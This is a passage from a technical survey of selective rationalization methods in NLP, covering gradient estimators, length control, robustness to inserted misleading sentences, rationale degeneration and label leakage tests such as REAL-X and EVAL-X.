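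Bastings and colleagues also replaced ordinary attention with HardKuma in a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a target of 10% non-zero attention weights and got 8.5%, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. HardKuma improves both the gradient and the control of length, and none of these experiments separates the two effects.

### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through gradient

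Most later versions of RNP use the Gumbel-softmax instead. If p is the probability of selecting a word, the soft mask entry is

m = σ((log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀)/τ),

where g₁ and g₀ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a setting called the temperature. The entry exceeds 0.5 with probability p, so it behaves like a blurred coin toss. Suppose that p is 0.60 for "peach" and that g₁ − g₀ comes out at 0.62. At τ = 1 the entry is 0.736, and raising p to 0.61 moves it to 0.744, so there is a gradient to follow. At τ = 0.1 the entry is above 0.9999, close to a real "yes", but the same change in p hardly moves it. A low temperature makes the mask nearly binary and leaves most draws with almost no gradient.

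Soft entries are also never exactly zero, so during training every word reaches the predictor, if only faintly. The straight-through gradient deals with this by using two different values:

- Forward: M = 1 if m > 0.5, otherwise M = 0
- Backward: ∂M/∂θ is replaced by ∂m/∂θ

The predictor then receives a true yes-or-no mask, and backpropagation proceeds as if the rounding had not happened. The resulting gradient is biased, which is why Bastings and colleagues avoided the method. Suppose one word contributes (M − 0.5)² to the loss. The contribution is 0.25 whether the word is selected or left out, so the true gradient for p is zero. The simplest straight-through rule, which sets ∂M/∂p to 1, uses a slope of +1 when the word is in and −1 when it is out. At p = 0.9 these average 0.8, so training lowers p even though this does not reduce the expected loss. Drawing more masks would not help, because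 the average itself is wrong. HardKuma's gradient does not have this bias, though its objective includes the fractional masks.

### The sparse information bottleneck

A different way to control length appears in the work of Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, which later comparisons call VIB. They had found REINFORCE unstable and used the Gumbel-softmax for the gradient. The new part is the penalty. An information bottleneck is a summary Z that keeps what matters for the label Y and as little else about the input X as possible. For a mask over whole sentences, they arrive at the loss

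prediction loss + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π), with KL(p ‖ π) = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π)).

The generator selects sentence j with probability pⱼ, π is the desired share of selected sentences, and β weights the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far pⱼ is from π. In a document of 20 sentences with π = 0.1, the penalty before weighting is 46.1 if the generator is certain to select every sentence and 2.1 if it is certain to select none. This penalty therefore applies even to an empty rationale, whereas a penalty per selected word is lowest when the rationale is empty.

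The penalty is lowest, at zero, when every sentence has a 10% chance of being selected. Firmly selecting two sentences and rejecting the other 18 gives a penalty of 6.5, so the prediction loss has to push the generator toward firm choices. At test time, the system takes the top-scoring share π of sentences, so each one is either selected or rejected.

VIB kept the length of its selections close to the target. For the BoolQ questions in the ERASER benchmark, with a target of 20% of the sentences, masks sampled from VIB averaged 22%, and those from a model with a penalty for exceeding the target averaged 4%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a passage, the averages were 21% and 17% for the same target. VIB also predicted better than the penalty model on all six datasets, usually by a point or two. On FEVER it scored 84.7, against 83.3 for the penalty model and 89.5 for a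 model that read the full text. VIB's score rose to 88.8 when a quarter of the training examples came with rationales marked by people. Paranjape and colleagues tuned all the models on how well their rationales matched human ones in the development data, so even the versions trained without human rationales relied on some for tuning.

In deriving their penalty, they treat a term for the information in the input text as a constant and drop it. What remains limits how far the *mask* depends on the text, and they note that a mask of all ones satisfies this perfectly while passing on the whole document. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, a system for medical diagnosis, take up the missing part. With M for the mask, they minimise

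−I(Y; Z) + β I(Z; X) + λ · (number of selected features).

If X fully determines the mask, I(Z; X) equals H(Z), the entropy of the selected content. Limiting the number of features doesn't limit this entropy. A feature with two equally likely values carries one bit, and one with 1,024 equally likely values carries ten, so two independent features can carry 2 bits or 20. In the paper's toy example, two pairs of features separate the classes about equally well, and only the entropy term favours the pair whose values are less spread out.

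The argument is sound and would also apply to words, although Yang and colleagues worked with scans, gene data and clinical records. Their experiments are less direct evidence for it. The system predicted COVID-19 severity with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier method, but their ablation study removes a data source or substitutes a random mask, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term.

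### Choosing the mask without sampling

*SPECTRA*, the 2021 rationalizer by Guerreiro and Martins, has no random draws at all. The generator gives each word a score sᵢ, and the mask is the solution of an optimisation problem:

maximise Σ sᵢMᵢ + Σ rᵢMᵢMᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ Mᵢ², with 0 ≤ Mᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ Mᵢ ≤ B.

The rᵢ terms reward selecting neighbouring words, and B restores the hard limit on length from the original selection problem. The squared term makes the mask change smoothly with the scores. For example, without the reward for neighbours, if "peach", "bread" and "watery" score 1.9, 1.2 and 0.1, and B = 2, the mask is (1, 1, 0). If the score of "watery" rises to 0.3, the mask becomes (1, 0.95, 0.05), because "bread" and "watery" now share the budget left after "peach". Zeros are exact, as with HardKuma, but some entries can be fractional.

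Guerreiro and Martins trained each method with five random seeds. The table shows the mean squared error on beer ratings and the rationale F1 on beer and hotel reviews, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. At test time, they selected the highest-scoring unbroken span of a fixed length for REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax. The last row is from *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*.

| Method | Beer error | Beer F1 | Hotel F1 |
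|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.020 | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.043 | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.019 | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| SPECTRA | 0.017 | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |
| Sequential k-subsets | 0.020 | 0.63 (0.49–0.70) | – |

SPECTRA's main advantage is consistency across seeds. HardKuma had the best single run on beer by a wide margin and the best average on hotels, but some of its runs ended with empty rationales, even after careful tuning. These failures were hard to detect from the prediction error. None of the five HardKuma runs on beer had an error above 0.020, so a predictor that received no words did about as well as one trained with REINFORCE. The Gumbel-softmax had more than twice REINFORCE's error on beer, so a smoother gradient does not guarantee better predictions.

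The 2024 extension in the last row changes the limit from "at most" to "exactly" k words. The mask maximises Σ sᵢMᵢ − ½ Σ Mᵢ² with Σ Mᵢ = k, and the sequential version adds a reward for selecting neighbouring words. Without that reward, the F1 on beer was 0.42, so the preference for unbroken text accounts for about a third of the score. The extension's lead over SPECTRA is well within the spread between seeds. The predictor also receives a single vector, the sum of the word vectors weighted by the mask, instead of the masked words. Unselected words are therefore guaranteed to be excluded only if no earlier layer has mixed neighbouring words into those vectors.

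### Does the selection filter out distracting text?

If a rationalizer can leave out irrelevant text, adding such text should not easily mislead it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* with VIB, SPECTRA and an ordinary model that read the full text, all built on BERT. They added text to the beginning or end of the input, only at test time and without changing the correct answer. The additions were random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, or a sentence written to mislead, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable review of a beer's appearance.

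Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only a point or two, but the misleading sentences lowered scores far more. The table gives scores before and after adding the misleading sentences, averaged over the two positions. Scores are F1 for SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and accuracy for the other tasks. MultiRC is a reading comprehension test, and the hotel task is to judge cleanliness.

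| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the size of the drops, which were smaller for the rationalizers on four of the five datasets. The final scores are less favourable to the rationalizers. On SQuAD the full-text model was still ahead after the attack, and on MultiRC the three models ended up almost level. Beer is the clear success for the rationalizers, because the full-text model fell below the 68.9% it could have reached by always guessing the more common label. On the hotel reviews SPECTRA dropped almost to chance.

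The difference between beer and hotels depends largely on the added words. When the planted sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the hotel version of VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. The beer version selected the adjective in only 20.5% of cases when the sentence described tea as "horrible" or "fabulous". The sentence's position also mattered. On SQuAD, a misleading sentence lowered VIB's score from 77.1 to 72.1 when placed at the end and to 40.9 when placed at the beginning.

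For FEVER, Chen and colleagues grouped the results by what VIB selected when the planted sentence came first. Accuracy was 91.1% when it selected the real evidence but not the planted sentence, 83.3% when it selected both, and 73.6% when it selected only the planted one. When VIB was trained on human rationales, it selected the planted sentence in 89% of cases, up from 56%, probably because it had learned what relevant sentences look like and the planted ones were written to look relevant.

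Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the generator for selecting them. This raised VIB's accuracy on the attacked FEVER passages from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost the same as without an attack, although its training included no misleading sentences. Guaranteeing that unselected text cannot affect the prediction could not have achieved this alone, because the generator also reads the planted sentence and can select it.

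### Why a better gradient still selects the wrong words

These methods make training less noisy, and several let the user set the length of the rationale, but they leave the goal of the selection almost unchanged. The generator is still rewarded for selecting short text that predicts the label, whether or not that text is a reason for the label. For example, when a hotel review mentioned a "dirty" car, selecting "dirty" met the training criterion because the word had predicted poor cleanliness ratings in training. A more accurate gradient would only have taught the generator to select such words sooner.

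Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* that differentiable sampling solved the problem of training both networks together, but that the systems still choose text by its association with the label. When remarks about the palate predict the smell rating as well as remarks about smell do, even an exact gradient does not favour the remarks about smell. An exact gradient also does not stop the two networks from settling on a poor selection together.

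## The three-player game (2019) against rationales that encode the answer

The two networks can settle on a selection that contains no evidence for the label. The generator reads the whole review, so it can infer the label and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, by Yu, Chang, Zhang and Jaakkola, calls this failure degeneration and addresses it by adding a third network, trained to predict the label from the words the generator left out.

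### How one word can carry the label

Their example is a task with two labels, 0 and 1, in which the full text always determines the label. The generator selects only the first word when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. If 1 stands for a high smell score, the rationale for the invented beer review is "fast", from the remark about the beer going flat. For a review with a low score, it might be "Pours". Masked text keeps its length, with zeros in place of the missing words, so the predictor can get the label from the position of the remaining word and ignore its meaning.

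This one-word rationale is compact, and it is sufficient because the predictor is always right. With balanced labels, it carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, so no other rationale can do better on the MMI criterion. But "fast" is not a reason for a high smell score. The guarantee of exclusion still holds, since the predictor received nothing else, but it no longer helps anyone check the decision, because the generator made that decision from words outside the rationale.

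This works only if the generator can infer the label itself. If it infers the label correctly for 88% of reviews, a predictor that reads the signal perfectly will also be right 88% of the time. The generator is then doing the classification, and the predictor only decodes its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a selector bases its decision on one span but passes on another that leads the predictor to the same answer.

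Training can produce such a code by amplifying a chance correlation. Suppose that every review contains a full stop, so the presence of one doesn't help predict the score. Early in training, the generator happens to select a full stop in 60% of the high-scoring reviews and 40% of the low-scoring ones. If the labels are balanced, 60% of the rationales with a full stop now come from high-scoring reviews, and the predictor learns to lean towards "high" when it receives one. The generator then lowers its loss by selecting full stops more often in good reviews and less often in bad ones. Liu and colleagues analysed this process in 2025. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, RNP selected just "." from a favourable review of a beer's appearance and predicted the right label.

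They also tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. They trained a generator to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, and trained a predictor on the selected words. On the smell task, this predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% when given the same selections. The first predictor did not maintain its 95% accuracy on validation reviews, so it had largely memorised accidental patterns in its training data. A code that the generator uses consistently is harder to notice, because the generator also applies it to new reviews.

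Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect degeneration. In their paper on FR, a rationalizer whose generator and predictor share one encoder, Liu and colleagues started training from generators they had skewed to induce degeneration. On the palate reviews, a slightly stronger skew cut RNP's rationale F1 from 42.7% to 10.8%, while its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.1%. FR's F1 was still 58.1% with the stronger skew.

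Yu and colleagues looked for degeneration in RNP without any such push, using only the parts of reviews that describe appearance. They penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. RNP tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. Their system reached 80.4% and chose phrases such as "thick lacing". They suspect that RNP's generator used some colours as a signal for good reviews and others for bad ones. The evidence is indirect, because colour may correlate with the rating, and a review that mentions only one colour gives the generator little choice.

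### A third network reads the complement

A degenerate rationale leaves the real evidence in the complement. If the generator selects only "fast", the complement Zᶜ still contains "ripe peach" and "really inviting". The three-player game adds a complement predictor, which trains to predict the label from Zᶜ, just as the ordinary predictor trains on Z. The game penalizes the generator unless the complement predictor does worse than the ordinary predictor by a margin of at least h.

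The paper uses one symbol for two different losses, so separate names are clearer:

- L_rat: the lowest cross-entropy that the predictor can reach from Z
- L_comp: the lowest cross-entropy that the complement predictor can reach from Zᶜ
- L_gap = max(L_rat − L_comp + h, 0)
- L_length = max(Σ Mᵢ − s, 0)
- L_switch = max(Σ |Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁| − c, 0)

The generator minimises

L_rat + λ₁L_gap + λ₂L_length + λ₃L_switch,

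where the λs are fixed weights. Take h = 0.2. A rationale that contains most of the evidence might give L_rat = 0.30 and L_comp = 0.60, so L_gap is zero. With the one-word code, the complement is almost the whole review, and both losses might be 0.28. L_gap is then 0.20, and the generator can reduce it only by moving evidence into the rationale. The complement also has zeros where the selected words were, so a capable complement predictor could read the code itself by checking whether the first or the last word is missing.

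Training uses REINFORCE, with the negative of this loss as the reward. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Yu and colleagues keep the reward bounded by replacing its L_rat and L_comp terms with the two predictors' accuracies.

They prove that a mask which is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of the generator's objective. If both predictors are flexible enough, L_rat equals H(Y|Z) and L_comp equals H(Y|Zᶜ). H(Y|Z) reaches its lower bound, H(Y|X), exactly when the rationale is sufficient. L_gap reaches its lower bound, zero, exactly when the rationale is comprehensive. The last two terms reach their minimum, also zero, exactly when the rationale stays within its limits. A mask that meets all these conditions therefore minimizes every term, so it also minimizes their sum.

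The result depends on a good complement predictor. A weak one has a high loss even when the complement is full of evidence, so the generator is not penalized for leaving that evidence there. A mask that meets all the conditions must also exist, which is doubtful for a long review with praise in every sentence, because selecting s words may not remove all the praise. The theorem also concerns only the best possible solution and does not guarantee that training with noisy gradients will find it.

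### Predicting the label before selecting

Yu and colleagues also objected that RNP's predictions were clearly worse than those of a full-text model. They attribute this to the generator having no direct access to the outcome it is supposed to justify. In their introspective generator, a classifier trained beforehand on full texts first predicts a label ỹ, and a second network then computes the mask from the text and ỹ. The generator does not need the true label at test time, and the theorem still applies, because ỹ depends only on X.

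Without the complement predictor, this generator makes degeneration more likely. It no longer has to learn to infer the label, because ỹ is one of its inputs, and it only needs to pass on a single bit. One negative review called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", with no head and no lacing. The introspective generator selected ". looks", "no" and "no". After Yu and colleagues added the complement predictor, the generator selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

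They tested the versions on appearance ratings, which they turned into two balanced classes. The first three columns of the table show results on whole beer reviews, where people had marked about 18% of the words. The last two show results on a harder task that used only the passage about appearance, so a generator could no longer succeed by finding the right topic. It could also select only eight words on average. All figures are percentages.

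| Model | Accuracy (10% of words) | Precision (10%) | Recall (20%) | Accuracy, appearance passages | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.70 | 17.75 | 19.84 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| RNP | 82.05 | 86.14 | 79.98 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RNP + complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 85.16 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.10 | 68.37 | 59.63 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective + complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 79.40 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

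A model that read the whole review reached an accuracy of 87.59%. The introspective generator alone came within half a point of that using a tenth of the words, but its precision was almost 18 points below RNP's. On the appearance passages, its complement predicted the label nearly as well as its rationale did, and better than the text left after removing random words, as we would expect if the rationales had degenerated. Adding the complement predictor brought precision back up to 85.67% and reduced complement accuracy to 73.6%, but accuracy fell by one or two points.

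RNP benefited less. Its recall rose by five points, but its precision and complement accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it had not degenerated badly on these data. The full system's rationales matched the human marks no better than RNP's, so its advantage over RNP is mostly in accuracy. No version came close to leaving an uninformative complement. With no text, a model would get 51.3% of the appearance passages right, far below the complement accuracy of 73.6%.

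A test with human readers supports the same conclusion. Two evaluators read appearance passages in which asterisks covered the rationale. They first had to guess the sentiment, then say whether the visible text had been enough to judge it. Yu and colleagues chose this order because people who can answer "unknown" immediately may do so to save time. The evaluators answered "unknown" for 43.5% of the passages with RNP and 54.0% with the introspective three-player system. Their guesses were right 63.5% of the time with RNP and 58.0% with the three-player system, compared with 50% by chance. The three-player system has both a different generator and an added complement predictor, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

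On the AskUbuntu questions, RNP's complement was more useful than its rationale. With 20% of the words selected, ranking by the rationale gave a MAP of 43.64, and ranking by the complement gave 47.84. Adding the third network reversed the order, with 48.58 for the rationale and 46.13 for the complement, but the gap remained small. Yu and colleagues point out that these questions contain too many informative words for a short rationale to include.

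Because the three-player system tries to leave nothing predictive in the complement, it can also select words that only correlate with the label. One example, from a task on identifying the relation between two nouns, was a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans. The company and its product were enough to identify the relation, but the system also selected "working" and "loans".

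Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, which compared two-player and three-player systems trained on film reviews. They measured comprehensiveness as the drop in the correct label's probability, averaged over deletions of 5% to 95% of the text. Adding the third network raised this score from 0.210 to 0.354, while a random ranking of words scored 0.238. But agreement with human marks fell from 0.516 to 0.458 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all rationale lengths. On scientific abstracts, both scores rose, but classification got worse.

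Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that the third player solves the encoding problem only "in part". In their alternative, a single model classifies the full text and marks the words that matter for each class. Training adjusts the marks to fit the classifier but does not adjust the classifier to fit the marks, so a code in the rationale cannot determine the prediction. On the film reviews, the model's rationales scored 0.851 for comprehensiveness. However, because the model predicts from the whole text, it loses the guarantee that unmarked words do not affect the prediction.

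### Competing to find evidence for each class

A review can contain reasons for both a high score and a low one, and RNP combines them in one rationale. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents CAR, a method that selects separate evidence for each class. CAR also protects against degeneration in a different way.

For the class "high", CAR has two generators and a discriminator. The factual generator selects text from reviews that have a high score. The counterfactual generator is trained to select text from low-scoring reviews that looks like evidence of a high score. The discriminator receives one selection at a time and estimates the probability d that it came from the factual generator. A matching set of three networks handles the class "low".

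Suppose that "inviting" appears in 40% of high-scoring reviews and 10% of low-scoring ones, while nearly every review has a comma. If the factual generator selects commas, the counterfactual generator can select them equally often, and the discriminator learns nothing. If the factual generator selects "inviting" wherever it appears, the counterfactual generator can match it in only 10% of its reviews. With balanced classes, a selection of "inviting" then gives

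d = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The factual generator's best strategy is therefore to choose words that are much more common in its own class. If it selects word i in a share fᵢ of its reviews, and the word appears in a share qᵢ of the other class, the counterfactual generator's best response is to select it in a share min(fᵢ, qᵢ). Punctuation is useless as a code because the counterfactual generator can copy it. The proof treats a text as a set of words and assumes that they occur independently within each class and that the generators select each one independently. Neither assumption holds for real phrases. For instance, a counterfactual generator can turn "not bad" into evidence against a product by leaving out "not".

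With about 10% of the words selected, CAR had the highest rationale F1 on five of the six beer and hotel tasks. It scored 50.9% on palate, compared with 47.5% for RNP, but only 40.1% on smell, where RNP scored 57.3%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked smell passages often mix praise and criticism, so evidence for one class covers only part of them. The gains were larger on Amazon reviews with separate lists of pros and cons. For books, F1 was 43.6% for CAR and 29.5% for RNP.

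Crowdworkers also read the rationales and tried to name both the aspect and the sentiment, with a one-in-six chance of guessing right. For palate, they succeeded 68% of the time with CAR and 50% with RNP. CAR's evidence for the wrong class was sometimes off topic. For a favourable review of a beer's appearance, it selected "really light body like water" as the negative evidence, which describes the palate.

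Liu and colleagues later added a similar opponent to RNP, an attacker that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "high", the attacker can select a full stop from a low-scoring review. Training then pushes the predictor towards 50–50 on the attacker's selections, which removes the reward for using the code. The attacker can also select real praise from a bad review, but Liu and colleagues show that the predictor still gives such praise a probability of at least 0.75 of being positive, provided that it is more common in positive reviews. With 10% of the words selected, the method raised RNP's F1 from 48.8% to 57.8% on appearance and from 63.7% to 66.6% on smell, though each figure comes from a single run.

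### Why pretrained models made it worse

The systems of 2019 used small recurrent networks. RNP selects worse rationales with a pretrained language model such as BERT, even though BERT has learned far more about words. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of network on smell reviews in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. RNP's rationale F1 was 41.8% with a one-layer GRU (a type of recurrent network), 44.9% with three layers and 32.0% with BERT.

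They also counted how often BERT-based RNP predicted correctly from a rationale that had little overlap with the marked words and many punctuation marks and function words, such as "of" and "and". With cut-offs of at most 20% overlap and at least 30% such tokens, this happened in 47.7% of the test reviews. The second cut-off is lenient. In the invented review, 4 of the 11 tokens in the smell sentence are function words or punctuation, or 36%, so even a perfect rationale would reach it. At 50%, which is harder to reach by accident, the share was 12.4%. (Yuan and colleagues call these cases "failure" and keep "degeneration" for selections of text that merely correlates with the label.)

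Their explanation is that the generator chooses words based on vectors that BERT has made similar, since each of its twelve layers mixes information between all the words of a text. If "peach" and a nearby comma have almost the same vector, the generator can easily select the comma, and a powerful predictor will learn to use whatever it gets. To measure the similarity, Yuan and colleagues computed the variance of each vector component across the words of a text and added up the variances. The total was much smaller in the last layer than in the other layers, for BERT and two related models, each in two sizes. A weakness of this measure is that it also shrinks when all the vectors get shorter, even if the words remain just as distinct relative to each other.

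The remedy, PLMR, divides one BERT model in two. The first seven layers act as the generator and the last five as the predictor, so selection takes place before the vectors become too similar. The last two generator layers also discard words step by step, and a word that one layer drops cannot return in the next. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and an extra term rewards it for predicting better from the rationale than from the full text:

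total loss = L_rat + L_full + λ · f(L_rat − L_full) + length and switch penalties,

where L_full is the loss on the full text and f is an increasing function. At test time, the predictor uses only the rationale. The guarantee of exclusion requires it to start again from the selected words' original vectors, as the paper's formula for the rationale specifies, because the vectors from the seventh layer already contain information about their neighbours.

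On short beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, the gains in F1 were large:

| BERT-based method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| PLMR without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement remained without the full-text terms, so it must come mainly from the new generator. PLMR also beat the best GRU-based systems in a separate comparison on longer reviews. With about 20% of the words selected, its F1 for smell was 81.9%, compared with 72.8% for the best GRU-based system. Six pretrained models all scored between 87.5% and 89.3% on appearance, so the result was not specific to BERT.

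Yuan and colleagues also varied the dividing line between generator and predictor from layer 1 to layer 11, averaging over five random seeds. F1 was highest at layer 7 and fell on either side. This fits their account of similar vectors, but each layer added to the generator is also taken from the predictor, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. They measured agreement with human marks but not how much evidence remained in the complement, so PLMR's rationales may match those marks better and still leave out evidence that a complement predictor could find.

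## REAL-X (2021) and later tests for label leakage

Label leakage occurs when the generator's choice of features gives the predictor information about the label, apart from the content of those features. It can happen whether the generator selects words from a text, pixels from an image or columns from a row of a table. Tables are convenient for studying leakage because researchers can generate the data themselves, so they know which features matter in each row and can count the ones that a system leaves out.

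### What a blank can tell the predictor

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presented L2X, a method for explaining an existing classifier. Its generator selects a user-set number of features. Its predictor is trained together with the generator to reproduce the classifier's output from those features, with the rest set to zero. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) restates L2X as a generator and predictor trained on the classifier's labels, which makes it close to RNP except for the source of the labels. L2X explains an input with one pass through the generator, whereas LIME runs the classifier thousands of times.

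L2X does not always leak the label. When it selected ten words from each film review in a set averaging 231 words, the original classifier made the same prediction from those words as from the full review in over 90% of cases. Crowdworkers who read only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. Neither the classifier nor the crowdworkers had trained with the generator, so they could not have learned a code for signaling the label.

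*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2018) dropped the fixed k, so the number of selected features can vary between inputs. It adds a penalty λ for each selected feature and trains its generator by sampling, as REINFORCE does. A third network predicts from all the features, and training subtracts its score to reduce the noise in the gradient. This subtraction is a version of the correction Lei had listed as future work.

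Both methods replace unselected features with a fixed value, and that value can become a signal. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, explain this with a café. Below 20 °C, its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20 °C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature therefore matters every day, because it decides which sales count. Yet the two networks can settle on this arrangement:

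| Day | Features that matter | Features selected | Temperature the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | the same three | 8 |
| 27 °C | temperature, coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 0 |

The predictor learns that a zero means "warm", and a real reading of exactly zero is too rare to cause confusion. The predictor's output is as accurate as before, and the loss falls by λ on each warm day. If 60% of days are warm, the average loss falls by 0.6λ, and the explanation omits temperature on those days. Replacing the omitted temperature with the average temperature or a special symbol would not help, since any fixed value can signal "warm" in the same way.

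In this café the networks could even leave out the temperature on cold days, because selecting hot chocolate already shows that the day is cold. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that if each branch of a decision uses a different set of features, the system with the lowest loss leaves out the feature that only chooses the branch. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, doctors judge a patient's risk of death from cardiac imaging, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained system could use troponin to choose between the two without ever including it in the selected features.

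They also proved that one selected feature is enough to transmit the label if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 possible one-pixel masks, and only ten are needed to encode the digit. There are 307,721 masks with up to two pixels, so the generator could also transmit finely graded probabilities.

In all these cases, the predictor learns the probability of the label given both the selected values and the fact that this generator selected them. This violates a condition stated in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). For L2X's claim to maximise mutual information to hold, its predictor must output p(Y | x_S), the probability of the label given the selected values alone.

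Chen and colleagues had tested L2X on data with a switch like the café's temperature, and it did better than five other methods. But they scored each row by the median rank of its five true features. If the switch ranks last of ten and the other four true features rank first to fourth, the median is still 3, the best possible score.

### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, keeps the generator's selections out of the predictor's training. The two networks have separate objectives:

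- Predictor: maximise the average of log q(Y | r ⊙ X), where each rᵢ is a fair coin toss
- Generator: maximise the average of log q(Y | M ⊙ X) − λ Σ Mᵢ, where M is the generator's own mask

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label. The user can train the predictor fully before training the generator, or update both in each step. Jethani and colleagues found that the two schedules perform similarly. They train the generator with REBAR, a form of REINFORCE that uses a smooth approximation of the mask to reduce noise.

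Coin tosses depend on neither the input nor the label, so the pattern of blanks in the predictor's training data carries no information. In the café, temperature is blank on half of the cold days and half of the warm ones, so the chance of a warm day stays at 60% when the temperature is blank. If the generator later hides the temperature on a warm day, the predictor assigns some probability to a cold day and predicts worse, so training pushes the generator to select the temperature. The proof is that all 2ⁿ masks are equally likely, so the predictor's objective is a plain average over them, and the best possible output for each mask is p(Y | x_S).

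Jethani and colleagues also use this kind of predictor to judge selections made by other methods, and in that role they call it EVAL-X. They compare it with two earlier tests. The first, used by Chen and colleagues, gives the masked input to a classifier trained on complete inputs, which may respond unpredictably to blanks because it never trained on them. The second, called ROAR, trains a new classifier on the masked inputs, so that classifier can learn the code too. EVAL-X is trained on inputs with many blanks, but none placed by the generator. If a method's own predictor is accurate and EVAL-X is not, the selections probably contain a code.

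A good EVAL-X score does not rule out every kind of leakage, however. Suppose a beer review describes the smell as both "really inviting" and "a bit stale". A generator that has inferred the rating from the full review can select the praise when the rating is high and the complaint when it is low. EVAL-X would predict correctly both times, because each phrase is ordinary evidence for its label, but the generator would have chosen between the phrases using words that the predictor did not receive.

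### Switches, digits and X-rays

The first experiment used three synthetic datasets with 11 random features. The eleventh is a switch whose sign decides which group of the other features determines the label. Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X to separate the effect of random masks from that of REAL-X's other changes. BASE-X has the same gradients and penalty as REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. The table gives the range across the three datasets, in per cent.

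| Method | Switch selected | Important features found | Selected features that were unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 | 93.5–98.4 | 2.6–10.7 |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5 | 78.5–81.1 | 19.0–22.0 |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2 | 80.4–86.3 | 1.1–3.1 |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0 | 75.6–84.7 | 1.1–1.6 |

BASE-X missed the switch about as often as the older methods, so joint training must be the main cause. REAL-X selects more unimportant features because its predictor has a broader task. EVAL-X was not very sensitive on these data. On the first dataset, its accuracy was 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.5% with BASE-X's, although BASE-X had selected the switch in only 35% of rows. Because the data had only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could also train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets and compare EVAL-X with them. EVAL-X's values for AUROC, the chance that a model scores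 a random positive case above a random negative one, were slightly too low, by at most 0.027.

The contrast was much larger on MNIST, 70,000 images of handwritten digits. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels but kept accuracy within 5% of that of a model that saw the whole image.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
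| Whole image | 97.8% | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

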